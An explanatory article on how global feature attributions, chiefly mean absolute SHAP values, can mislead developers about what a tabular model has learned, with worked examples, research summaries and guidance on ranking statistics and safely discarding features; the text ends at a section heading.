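# Overconfidence in global feature attributions: how summary importance scores mislead developers about what a model has learned

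## What is a global feature attribution?

A global feature attribution is a list of importance scores that describe how much each input to a machine-learning model matters across a whole dataset. Developers usually see it as a bar chart with the longest bar on top. Software calculates how much each input contributed to each prediction, then averages the sizes of those contributions. The chart is quick to read, and developers rely on it. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers, and all ten said they used such rankings somewhere in their work. But the chart reduces thousands of predictions to one number per input, and a reader can become more confident about what the model has learned than that number warrants.

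The models discussed here work on tabular data, meaning a table with one row per case and one column per property, or feature. In the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US Census, each row is a person, and the features include age, education, marital status and occupation. A developer trains a model on rows with a recorded outcome (here, whether the person earned at least $50,000 a year), and the model then predicts the outcome for a new row from its features. For tables like this, developers often choose gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, trained one with 6,765 trees to predict the risk of death from medical records. Nobody can work out how such a model uses blood pressure by reading the trees.

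A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model makes decisions in general. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) describe the limits of both. A global explanation simple enough to follow has to differ from a complicated model somewhere. A local explanation can stay close to the model around one case, but it may not hold even for a quite similar case. Averaging many local explanations is meant to give an overview while keeping their fidelity to the model, but van der Linden and colleagues caution that any rule for averaging brings in assumptions about how single cases represent the whole.

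### Dividing one prediction among the features

A local attribution is a score for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It builds on 1953 work in game theory by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked how players should split their joint winnings when what each player adds depends on who else is already playing. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

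The calculation needs a value function, v(S): the output to expect from the model given only the features in some set S. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

```
φᵢ = sum over all sets S that leave out i of
     [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]
```

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, and it has a plain meaning. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in expected output at the moment of a feature's reveal.

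Take an invented lender whose model scores applicants on income and debt. For one applicant the value function runs as follows.

| Features revealed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 30 |
| income only | 50 |
| debt only | 20 |
| income and debt | 60 |

Income raises the score from 30 to 50 if it comes first and from 20 to 60 if it comes after debt, so its SHAP value is ((50 − 30) + (60 − 20)) / 2 = 30. Debt lowers the score from 30 to 20 if it comes first and raises it from 50 to 60 if it comes after income, so its SHAP value is ((20 − 30) + (60 − 50)) / 2 = 0. Perhaps the model treats a large debt as a bad sign in general but as evidence of creditworthiness in someone who earns a lot. Debt changes this applicant's score by 10 points in both orders, but its SHAP value is zero because the two changes cancel.

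The two SHAP values add up to 30, which is the applicant's score of 60 minus the average score of 30. SHAP values always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this average the base value. Adding the SHAP values to it gives the prediction, a property they call "local accuracy". They proved that Shapley's method is the only way to split a prediction into a sum of feature scores that has local accuracy and two further properties: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution or leaves it the same (consistency). The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley's split to a makeshift one, but it doesn't justify reading a zero as "no effect", as the lender's applicant shows.

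Calculating SHAP values exactly takes a lot of computation. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues' mortality data had 79 features, which form about 6 × 10²³ different sets. For models in general, software estimates the values from a sample of the sets, usually with KernelSHAP, an algorithm from the 2017 paper. For tree models, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a method that calculates the exact values in a practical time.

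### What "given only these features" means

A trained model cannot run on half a row. To find v(S), software has to fill in the other features with something, and there are two common ways to do it. The interventional value function keeps the features in S fixed and draws the rest from the data regardless of S. The observational value function draws the rest only from cases that match on S. In symbols, with x for the case at hand and X for a random case from the data:

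```
interventional:  v(S) = average of f(x's values on S, X's values elsewhere)
observational:   v(S) = average of f(X) among cases where X matches x on S
```

The interventional version of "debt only" pairs this applicant's debt with the income of every applicant in the data, runs the lender's model on each made-up pair and averages the results. The observational version uses only the incomes of applicants who owe the same amount.

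The choice matters whenever features are statistically dependent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and notes that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. In an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), a model has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs the first without using the second. Suppose the features have the same value 90% of the time, and take a row where both are 1. The interventional version gives the first feature 0.5 (the prediction of 1 minus the average of 0.5) and the second 0. In the observational version, learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because the first is then probably 1 as well. The unused feature therefore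 gets 0.2, and the first gets 0.3.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP values for body mass index were zero, but observational values were not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

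Critics of the observational version argue that a developer who wants to know what a model does should not see credit going to a feature the model ignores. Critics of the interventional version object that its made-up rows may describe impossible people, and a model's behaviour on impossible people is little guide to its behaviour on real ones. Chen and colleagues think each version suits a different job, and they tested two. In the first, hypothetical loan applicants tried to lower their predicted risk of default by resetting their highest-ranked features to the average. The risk fell much faster when they used the interventional rankings. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and trained a sparse linear model on it. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit over correlated genes that the sparse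 model had dropped.

This favours the interventional version for a developer who wants to know what a particular model has learned. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that this version is also the more widely used, because sampling from matching cases is hard. But software has differed in which version it computes. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values observationally and then approximated them by assuming independent features, while the 2019 tree method by default estimated conditional averages from the structure of the trees. Two charts with the same axis label can therefore use different value functions, which few readers would think to check.

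### From local scores to a ranked chart

Course slides from SLDS LMU, in Munich, explain how to turn SHAP values into a global attribution. You run SHAP on every row of the data and collect the results in a table with one row per case and one column per feature. You then average the absolute values in each column.

```
importance of feature j = (1/n) × sum over all n cases of |φⱼ|
```

This is the aggregate SHAP value, also called the mean absolute SHAP value. Suppose the invented lender has only three applicants.

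| Applicant | Score | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | +30 | 0 |
| Second | 18 | −18 | +6 |
| Third | 12 | −12 | −6 |
| Plain average | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | | 20 | 4 |

If the averages kept the signs, pushes up and pushes down would cancel, and both features would seem not to matter. With absolute values, income scores 20 and debt 4, so a bar chart would show income as five times as important. The chart would not show that debt helped one applicant and hurt another, or that debt counted half as much as income for the third applicant.

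The SHAP package, free Python software that grew out of this research, draws the chart with a single command. SHAP's *bar plot* documentation uses the Adult data and states that a feature's global importance "is taken to be" its mean absolute SHAP value over the given samples. By default the chart shows at most ten bars. The bars are in the units of the model's output, which for this income model are log-odds, so equal differences in bar length do not mean equal differences in probability. A developer can also plot separate bars for groups such as men and women.

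Two other charts in the package show individual cases. One of them, the beeswarm plot, gives each feature a row with one dot for every case. According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, a dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low, and dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. In the income model's plot, the colours show that young people get lower predictions, which the bar chart does not show. In the mortality model of Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, several medical tests had long tails of dots to the right because each test greatly raised the predicted risk for a small number of people. The plot still orders the rows by mean absolute SHAP value unless the developer changes the setting.

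A dependence plot shows one feature's value against its SHAP value. In SHAP's *scatter plot* documentation, the plot for age climbs steeply between 20 and 40. People of the same age have different SHAP values for age, so the dots spread vertically. This spread is a sign of interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added more to the predicted risk of younger people than of older ones.

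The SHAP team introduced these plots in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) and offered the beeswarm as a replacement for the bar chart. But according to *φ-Table* (2025), the common format for a global SHAP report is still a ranking by magnitude, with no summary of direction, uncertainty or stability. A beeswarm plot takes longer to read than a bar chart, and a model with several hundred features needs several hundred dependence plots.

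### Other ways to describe a whole model

Permutation importance is computed on the model as a whole, rather than by averaging local scores. It shuffles one column of the data, so that the values no longer match their rows, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, treat this kind of importance as how much a model relies on a feature for its accuracy. Because a feature may be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another, they compute the range of its importance across all the models that perform well.

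*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to accuracy. Its value function is the error from always predicting the average, minus the error from predicting with the features in S. The scores add up to the model's total reduction in error compared with always predicting the average. SAGE gives two identical features equal credit, whereas removing features one at a time makes both look useless, because a model retrained without one can use the other and loses no accuracy.

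The difference between an accuracy-based score and an aggregate SHAP value is easy to miss on a chart. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that mean absolute SHAP can be computed without labels, the record of true outcomes. It measures how far a feature moves predictions, and counts moves toward and away from the true outcome equally. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues describe a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, reduced the model's error at first, but began to increase it after the staff and technology for treating the disorder changed. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values alone would not show this. Accuracy-based scores are limited too, because a feature that does little for a poor model may be highly predictive in a better one, as scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*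 documentation points out.

A developer can also choose a model that needs no attribution at all. A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts by adding up one curve per feature:

```
prediction = constant + curve₁(x₁) + curve₂(x₂) + … + curve_d(x_d)
```

Anyone can plot a GAM's curve for age and see where it rises, flattens or jumps. Okeson and colleagues class GAMs among "glass-box" models, whose internals give an accurate view of the whole model. The lender's model could not be a GAM of this form, because debt lowered the score in one order and raised it in the other. In a GAM, revealing a feature changes the interventional expectation by the same amount in every order. This amount, the SHAP value, is the height of the curve at this person's value minus the curve's average height. A dependence plot of a GAM therefore has no vertical spread and traces the curve. A developer can still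 reduce each curve to a bar, but the bar doesn't show the curve's shape.

### How researchers measure what readers understand

Testing whether these charts mislead people requires measuring people's understanding. Perceived understanding is how well someone says they understand a model. Researchers measure it by asking people, typically for a rating from "not at all" to "very well". Objective understanding is how well someone answers questions about the model that have known answers. Researchers might ask participants to predict the model's output for a new case, say which of two changes would alter a prediction more, or find a fault that the researchers planted. For the lender's model, one such question is whether learning the first applicant's debt changes the expected score once income is known. The expected score rises from 50 to 60, so someone who took the SHAP value of zero to mean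 that debt has no effect would answer incorrectly.

Overconfidence is perceived understanding, or stated confidence, that exceeds what such tests justify. It is hard to measure because a self-rating of six out of seven and a test result of 60 per cent are on different scales. One solution is to have participants estimate the probability that each of their answers is correct. If they are 85 per cent sure on average and right 60 per cent of the time, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. Another is to compare groups. If a chart raises self-ratings without changing test results, it has widened the gap between perceived and actual understanding, even if the original size of that gap is unknown. A study that records only confidence cannot show whether people are overconfident. People who become less sure after seeing more charts may have been overconfident before, or they may have been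 right and are now confused.

Over-trust is the behavior of accepting a tool's output, or the model it describes, without the checks that the evidence calls for. Researchers can measure it by inserting a wrong or implausible explanation and seeing who objects, or by counting how often people follow a mistaken recommendation. Over-trust can occur without overconfidence, since a developer may admit to not understanding a model and still approve it because the chart looks sensible.

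Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire NASA developed in the 1980s. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes weighting them by how relevant each participant considers them to the task. Because the ratings are self-reported, a chart could score well if people find it easy but misread it, so careful researchers also compare the ratings with test results and the time people took.

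## What does averaging the scores hide?

Imagine a GAM that makes predictions for 100 people from three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. Fifty people have A, ten have B and one has C, and nobody has both B and C. The last three rows of the table describe the same SHAP values in ways a bar chart does not.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have the feature | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| SHAP value for each of them | +0.2 | +1 | +10 |
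| SHAP value for everyone else | −0.2 | −0.111 | −0.101 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Highest minus lowest value | 0.4 | 1.11 | 10.1 |
| 95th minus 5th percentile | 0.4 | 1.11 | 0 |
| People for whom it is the largest influence | 89 | 10 | 1 |

A bar chart would give the three features bars of equal length. Yet having A raises a prediction by 0.4, while having C raises it by 10.1, about 25 times as much. The bars match because C is so rare. If a share p of people have a yes-or-no feature, and having it changes the prediction by b, then in a GAM:

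```
SHAP value for people with the feature:   b × (1 − p)
SHAP value for people without it:        −b × p
mean absolute SHAP value:                 2 × p × (1 − p) × |b|
```

The formula gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for A and 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10.1 = 0.2 for C. Lundberg and colleagues object that a bar chart conflates the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence. This formula multiplies the two, and nobody can recover them from the product. A feature that 99 people have and one lacks could produce the same bar as C.

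The average also hides how the scores are spread. Every person's score for A has a size of 0.2, but no one's score for B or C does. Half of C's bar comes from a single person, and the bar would disappear if a developer removed that person from the data and recalculated the scores.

The bars also leave out the sign, as in the lender's chart. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured what averaging loses when SHAP is applied to internal components of a language model. The researchers disabled components while the model processed 100 sentences, then compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values and with global ones. The sentence's own values better predicted the direction of the effects. They also seemed better at ranking the components by importance, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only components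 active in the sentence. In this experiment, averaging lost information about direction but little about the order of importance among active components.

### From the average to the individual

Someone who sees three equal bars may conclude that A, B and C matter equally to a given person's prediction. That conclusion is wrong for all 100 people. It is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from facts about their group.

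The classic demonstration is William Robinson's 1950 analysis of the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, even though immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. As *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains, Robinson showed mathematically that many different patterns among individuals can produce the same group totals. A mean absolute SHAP value has the same limitation, because very different sets of local scores can produce the same mean.

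The average correctly measures how far a feature typically moves predictions across the whole group. If you pick one of the 100 people at random, the expected size of each feature's score is 0.2. But the average can mislead a developer who uses it to explain a rejected applicant's score, or to conclude that a feature with a short bar is safe to ignore.

### Four ways to rank the same scores

Okeson and colleagues compared four ways of summarizing SHAP values on two models. One predicted income from the Adult data. The other used NHANES, a US health survey with blood tests and blood pressure readings, to predict each person's risk of death relative to a typical background risk. The researchers calculated SHAP values for all the training data and ranked the features by each statistic. Age ranked first in both models by the usual statistic, the mean absolute value, which makes sense because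 older people tend to earn more and are more likely to die soon.

Their second statistic is the range, the highest SHAP value of a feature minus its lowest. A large range means that the feature strongly influences at least some cases. In the income model, capital loss (money lost on investments) ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually high losses. A developer who saw only the usual chart would have little reason to look at capital loss. The range draws attention to it, but doesn't show whether the high losses are real or errors in the data. One extreme case can also inflate the range enough to move a feature up the ranking.

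To find effects on larger groups, Okeson and colleagues used the typical range, which is the 95th percentile of a feature's SHAP values minus the 5th. In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count also ranked high by typical range. The white count therefore seems to matter for a substantial number of people, whereas a few outliers may account for the red count's range. However, the typical range can miss any effect confined to fewer than 5% of cases. C has a typical range of zero, although it has the strongest effect of the three features. Lundberg and colleagues used data on 147,000 hospital procedures, 5% of which is 7,350, so the cut-off could hide an effect on thousands of procedures. Okeson and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of percentiles is somewhat arbitrary.

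The remaining statistic, frequency in the top three, works like a vote. Each person's features are in order of the absolute size of their SHAP values, and the top three get one vote each. In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, with a score of 0.73, but was in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Capital gain moves some predictions a long way and most of them hardly at all. Counting votes prevents a few huge scores from dominating the ranking, but it also discards their size, so a narrow third place counts as much as an overwhelming first. (With only three features every one of them would score 100%, which is why the table above counts first places.)

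These two models show that the four rankings can disagree this much outside invented examples, even about features near the top of the chart, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. None of the four statistics shows whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, a gap that *φ-Table* addresses. Okeson and colleagues suggest comparing the rankings instead of choosing one, although the developers they interviewed became less sure of what the model had learned when comparing them.

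Van der Linden and colleagues tested whether one summary is better than the others on models that classify text, where each word is a feature. They used LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, and combined its scores into global rankings in three ways. They then deleted words from each document in the order of a global ranking and recorded how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell. A good ranking should start with the words whose removal lowers that probability the most.

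LIME's own global formula takes the square root of a word's summed absolute scores. Deleting the words it ranked highest affected the model only slightly more than deleting words at random, because the formula favoured common words such as "the", which collect many small scores. Averaging a word's scores over only the documents that contain it worked much better. A third formula marks down words whose influence is spread over many topics. It was better still at finding the most influential words when the task was sorting posts into 20 topics, but slightly worse than the average when the task was telling positive reviews from negative ones. These tests checked the summaries directly against the models' behaviour, but they covered only text models explained with LIME, so the results may not carry over to SHAP on tables.

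### Groups for whom the model works differently

In the example of A, B and C, each feature has the same effect on everyone who has it. Real models often contain interactions, so a feature's effect can differ from group to group.

*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students in the majority usually study finance, while bright students in a small minority usually study maths. A model for identifying bright students can do well overall by picking finance majors. Finance would top the importance chart, and a developer might find this reasonable. The chart would not show that the model overlooks the brightest students in the minority.

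Checking every possible group for such differences is impractical because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes combined. Chang and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the group in which a feature's average local score differs most from its average in the whole dataset. They applied it to data from COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In a model trained to predict those scores, the SHAP values for age averaged 0.06 over the whole dataset but 2.35 in a group that made up 7% of the data and was defined mainly by being Black or Asian American. The average for everyone else must therefore be about −0.11.

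These averages keep the signs of the scores, so positive and negative scores partly cancel in the figure of 0.06. A chart of absolute values would give age a longer bar, but the bar would not show that age raises predicted scores in one group and slightly lowers them, on average, in the rest of the data. The figure of 2.35 is an extreme case because the algorithm searches for the largest gap it can find, though Chang and colleagues measured it on data they had kept out of the search.

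In about half of their comparisons, groups that combined several attributes had larger gaps than any group defined by a single attribute. The SHAP package can draw separate bars for men and women, but these would not reveal such a group. Even a simple split can reverse a ranking. In *Technical Report* (2026), which uses a method called causal ANOVA instead of SHAP, sex has more explanatory power than race among COMPAS defendants under 25 (0.103 against 0.035), but race has more among those over 45 (0.100 against 0.026).

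A hidden group can matter in practice. Chang and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The number of prior offences was much more important in a group, largely Native American and African American men, that made up about 9% of the training data. When the researchers trained a separate model for this group, accuracy rose by 7% and the false positive rate, the share of people wrongly predicted to reoffend, fell by 7.5%. They treat a difference in importance as a reason to investigate but not as proof of unfairness, because the feature may be correlated with the attributes that define the group.

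Groups can also receive the same prediction for opposite reasons. In simulated data, *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes two groups within one class. In one group, the first feature raises the model's output and the second lowers it. In the other, the effects are reversed. The researchers found the groups by clustering cases with similar SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues did the same with their mortality model and found groups of people who shared a level of risk for similar reasons. These groups included younger people with signs of inflammation and older people who were underweight, according to the Allen School's *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020). A bar chart merges all of these people into one ranking of features.

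Curves that show a feature's average effect at each of its values give more detail than a bar, but they can mislead in the same way. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) studied such curves in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. In a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working days and days off, and a single curve for the hour hides the difference. They call this aggregation bias. To avoid it, they divide the data into regions where the feature's effect is similar and draw one curve for each. *Effector* (2024), a software package for drawing such curves, includes a score for how much variation each average curve hides.

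### Does the beeswarm plot already solve the problem?

For a model with three features, a beeswarm plot mostly shows what the average hides. In a plot of the 100 people, feature A would have two equal piles of dots, B would have a large pile just below zero and a small one at +1, and C would have a pile near zero and a single dot far to the right. The colours would show which people have each feature. In the plot of Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, the long tails all stretch towards higher risk, so an abnormal test result can point to a much earlier death, but no result points to an unusually long life. High blood protein, for example, has low global importance but matters a great deal for a few people.

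The plot orders features by mean absolute SHAP value and shows only ten by default. In a larger model, it can therefore leave out a feature like C, whose huge effect on very few people would be visible if it were shown. SHAP's documentation notes that this order gives less emphasis to rare, large effects and explains how to sort by the largest absolute value instead, but a developer has to know about the problem to change the setting.

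The plot also doesn't show which dots belong to the same person. If the one person with C were also one of the ten with B, every row of the beeswarm would look the same, but B would be the largest influence for nine people instead of ten, and A for 90 instead of 89. How often a feature ranks in the top three depends on comparing features within each person, so nobody can read it off a beeswarm plot.

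Plotting every score also produces a great many dots. Lundberg and colleagues' kidney disease data had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits, which makes about 3.6 million dots. The hospital data had 2,185 features for the 147,000 procedures, or about 321 million dots, and at ten features per chart a developer would need 219 charts to see them all. Okeson and colleagues consider it too burdensome to explore and compare plots for hundreds or thousands of features, and say this is why developers turn to summary statistics. They add that comparing many features is hard even in a small model. Their interviewees had beeswarm plots from the start, but the researchers judged that the information in them was not noticeable enough to curb overconfidence.

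The other statistics can help a developer choose which plots to open. Someone with 2,185 features could sort them by range and by mean absolute value, then look first at those that, like capital loss, rank much higher on one list than the other.

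## Does a low score mean the model ignores the feature?

Developers often conclude that the model hardly uses the features with the shortest bars in the ranked chart, and drop them from the data. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting how well fine-tuning a model will work, started with 57 candidate features and kept 24, based on each feature's mean absolute SHAP value and whether its effect ran in the expected direction.

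Scientists are more cautious about dropping features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten studies that used mean absolute SHAP values, and most focused on the highest-ranked features, such as the top four of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment. But researchers can also treat a low score as a finding. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results.

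To test the inference, Bhattacharjee and colleagues define what it means to discard a feature safely. Take any two cases that match on every other feature. If the model always gives both the same prediction, the other features settle the prediction by themselves:

```
feature i can be discarded over a set of cases if, for all cases a and b in the set,
    a and b match on every feature except i   implies   f(a) = f(b)
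```

The question is whether an aggregate SHAP value of zero guarantees this.

### A zero for one case

For a single prediction it does not, as the lender's applicant showed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a more extreme case, a small decision tree with two features and these outputs:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
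|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the four combinations are equally common and both features are 1. Changing Feature 2 leaves the prediction at 1, so only a change to Feature 1 can alter it. Yet Feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and Feature 2 has a value of 0.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and these changes cancel. This tree was constructed as an example, but *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports cases from several datasets in which features irrelevant to a prediction received higher scores than relevant ones.

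Averaging over all four cases helps here. Feature 1's SHAP values are 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so its mean absolute value is 0.25 and it gets a bar on the chart. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that when the data contain every combination of feature values, a feature whose SHAP value is zero in every case has no effect on the model. But few real datasets contain every combination. A census, for example, won't include any five-year-olds with doctorates.

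### A zero for every case

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main counterexample has two features and data that lie on a ring. The function's value changes with both features around the ring, but the SHAP value of Feature 1 is zero at every point on it. They also give smaller versions on grids. The invented model below works the same way. Each feature is low, middle or high, and the data contain only four combinations, all equally common. The numbers in brackets are the model's outputs for combinations that never occur in the data.

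| | Feature 2 low | Feature 2 middle | Feature 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 low | (20) | 60 | (20) |
| Feature 1 middle | 50 | (50) | 50 |
| Feature 1 high | (80) | 40 | (80) |

The average prediction in the data is 50. For the case with a prediction of 60, Feature 1's SHAP value under the interventional value function is the average of its effects when added first and when added second. If Feature 1 is added first, the software combines its low value with a low Feature 2 a quarter of the time, a middle one half the time and a high one a quarter of the time. The expected output is (20 + 60 + 60 + 20) / 4 = 40, which is 10 below the average prediction. If Feature 1 is added second, the expected output rises from 50 to 60. The SHAP value is therefore (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0. It is also 0 in the other three cases, so Feature 1 has an aggregate SHAP value of 0, while Feature 2 has 5.

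Within the data, Feature 1 determines every prediction: 60 when it is low, 50 when it is in the middle and 40 when it is high. Going by its low score, a developer would drop Feature 1, but they could discard Feature 2 instead.

The chart is wrong because of the numbers in brackets. The expected output fell to 40 only because the software ran the model on combinations of feature values that no real case has, where the output is 20. The observational value function uses only matching cases, so it would give all the credit to Feature 1 here. However, it can also credit features the model never uses.

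Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their counterexamples with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints, rather than finding them in trained models. This works because SHAP values are sums of the function's outputs multiplied by fixed weights. The researchers required Feature 1's SHAP values to be zero wherever there were data, then maximized the difference between two outputs that would be equal if Feature 1 had no effect. The result shows that developers can't, in general, infer from a low score that a model ignores a feature, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model like this. Someone could also produce one on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that Slack and others used the same weakness in 2020 to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

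### Shuffling the columns

The remedy is to calculate SHAP values for the missing combinations too. What Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the extended support contains every combination of the values that the features take separately, which in the example is all nine cells of the table. They proved that a model ignores a feature throughout the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero throughout it. When they required the SHAP values to be zero on the whole extended support, their linear program could no longer find a counterexample.

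In practice scores are rarely exactly zero, so they also proved an approximate version. Suppose a model has d features and its output lies between 0 and 1. If a feature's aggregate SHAP value over the extended data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature stays close to the model:

```
mean squared difference between the two  <  d² × ε
```

This guarantee is weak when there are many features. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useful only if d² × ε is below 0.25. The aggregate SHAP value must therefore be below 0.0025 for a model with ten features, and below 0.00004 for the mortality model, which has 79. The difference is also averaged over the extended data, where real combinations of feature values may be rare.

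Bhattacharjee and colleagues knew of no result on how accurately KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values, so they proved a similar bound for KernelSHAP's own output, whether or not it matches the true SHAP values. The bound becomes d² × (ε + η), where η reflects how far KernelSHAP's output on a finite sample is from the value it would approach with unlimited data. Earlier research found this error to be small.

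A developer can apply the remedy without changing the SHAP software by shuffling each column of the data separately, running KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and averaging the absolute SHAP values as usual. Unlike permutation importance, this method shuffles every column and doesn't need the true outcomes. In the example, the four corner combinations would make up about a quarter of the shuffled rows. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of −20 or +20 in those rows and 0 elsewhere, so its score rises from 0 to about 5.

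Feature 2 still scores about 5, although a developer could discard it without changing any prediction for a real case. Shuffling therefore protects against dropping a feature the model depends on, but it doesn't identify every feature that is safe to drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, because better methods exist. They offer the shuffle to people who will use SHAP anyway.

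### When two features carry the same information

A low score can also mislead when no strange behaviour is hidden between the data points. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁, perhaps because two departments record the same measurement, and that x₃ is unrelated to both. Consider two models:

```
Model P:   2·x₁ + 1.5·x₃
Model Q:   x₁ + x₂ + 1.5·x₃
```

Since x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, the models always make the same predictions. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the feature's average. If that distance averages 1 for all three features, the aggregate SHAP values are as follows.

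| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | x₁ |
| Model Q | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | x₃ |

The models make identical predictions on this data, but a different feature has the longest bar in each chart. Each chart correctly describes how its own model uses its inputs, but neither shows what information the predictions require. In model P's chart, x₁ has the longest bar, but a developer could replace x₁ with x₂ and lose nothing. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, either x₁ or x₂ can be discarded over the data, but not both.

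The danger grows with the number of copies. If a model spread the weight of 2 evenly over 20 identical columns, each would score 0.1, far below the 1.5 of x₃. A developer who cut every feature scoring below 0.2 would remove all 20, which together are the model's largest source of information. Shuffling the columns would not help, because each feature's score in a linear model depends only on its own column. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' approximate guarantee covers dropping only one feature. It would be safer to drop one column, retrain and recalculate the scores before dropping another, because retraining would shift the lost weight to the remaining copies.

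The observational value function gives both models scores of 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 1.5 for x₃. Their charts then match, but model P's chart has a bar for x₂, which the model never uses.

Many real features overlap without being exact copies. The radius, perimeter and area of a tumour, for example, all measure its size. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied how boosted trees handle such groups. Each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees. If the first tree happens to split on radius, it removes some of the signal that radius and perimeter share, and what remains slightly favours radius. The advantage builds up over many trees until one feature has much of the group's SHAP importance, largely by chance. In their experiments, adding more trees to a single model made this imbalance worse.

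They measured how consistent the ranking was across repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. On a breast cancer dataset, the usual procedure of picking the best single model scored 0.376, while averaging the SHAP values of many separately trained models scored 0.925. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the gap was much smaller, 0.958 against 0.977, so correlation doesn't always make rankings unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the same researchers surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They also proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If two equally good models use a pair of features in opposite ways, a faithful ranking has to change when one model replaces the other.

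Unlike the ring example, this evidence comes from trained models. It shows that a feature can score low by accident in one training run and might rank near the top in the next.

### Used, needed or important in the world

A developer who says that a feature "doesn't matter" may be making any of three claims, and each requires a different test.

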